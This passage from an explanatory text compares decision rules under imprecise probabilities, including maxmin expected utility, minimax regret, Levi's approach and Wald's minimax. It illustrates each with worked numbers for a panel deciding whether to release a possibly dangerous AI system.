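In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the theory behind the rule in the top row, under the name maxmin expected utility. The rule assesses each option at the credence that is worst for that option, which makes it less cautious than it sounds. Releasing the system looks worst at 20%, and holding it back looks worst at 1%. At a cost ratio of 1 to 4.5, the expected costs at those credences are 0.9 for releasing and 0.99 for holding back, so the panel would release the system, although Karl, at 20%, would hold it back.

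This rule also gives all the influence to the most extreme members, and it can make a panel avoid free information. In the earlier coin example, the panel's credence in a match was 50% before the toss and ranged from 10% to 90% after it. Suppose the panel can take a bet that wins 3 if there is a match and loses 2 otherwise. Before the toss, the panel expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. After the toss, the worst expected result is a loss of 1.5, so the panel refuses whichever way the coin landed. A panel that knew this in advance would pay to decide without seeing the coin.

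In the table, regret is an option's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best option at the same credence. With two options, minimizing the greatest regret leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, here 10.5%. With three options, one that nobody should choose can affect the decision. At a ratio of 1 to 9, the greatest regret is 0.90 for holding back and 1.00 for releasing, so the panel holds the system back. Suppose the panel could also release the system much more widely, which would gain 0.5 if the system is safe and lose 30 if it is dangerous. That option is far too risky to choose, but missing its possible gain raises the greatest regret for holding back to about 1.19, so the panel would release the system in the ordinary way.

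Levi's approach allows any option that is best at some credence in the range. This reflects the disagreement but does not settle the decision, so the panel needs another rule to choose among the permitted options. Defaulting to the status quo settles it, but for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The panel would keep an already released system in use but hold back an identical unreleased one.

The rule in the bottom row is a simple case of the minimax criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for problems where nobody can justify a prior. Jeffrey objects that it assumes a malevolent Nature that picks whatever is worst for the person deciding, so people with different values would each have to assume that the world was arranged against them in particular. If holding back a safe system counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one as a loss of 19, a panel that followed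 the criterion would hold the system back even after a clean result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.8. Such a test misses a dangerous system with probability 0.2, so a policy of releasing after a clean result has an expected loss of 0.2 × 19, or 3.8, when the system is dangerous. The loss from always holding back is never more than 1. Jeffrey accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right, but says that nobody has explained when.

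Even a panel that agrees on a range of probabilities may not be able to combine its members' values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who share a set of priors and may be unable to rank some pairs of options. It proves that a counterpart of the Pareto principle for such people is incompatible with respecting their tastes.
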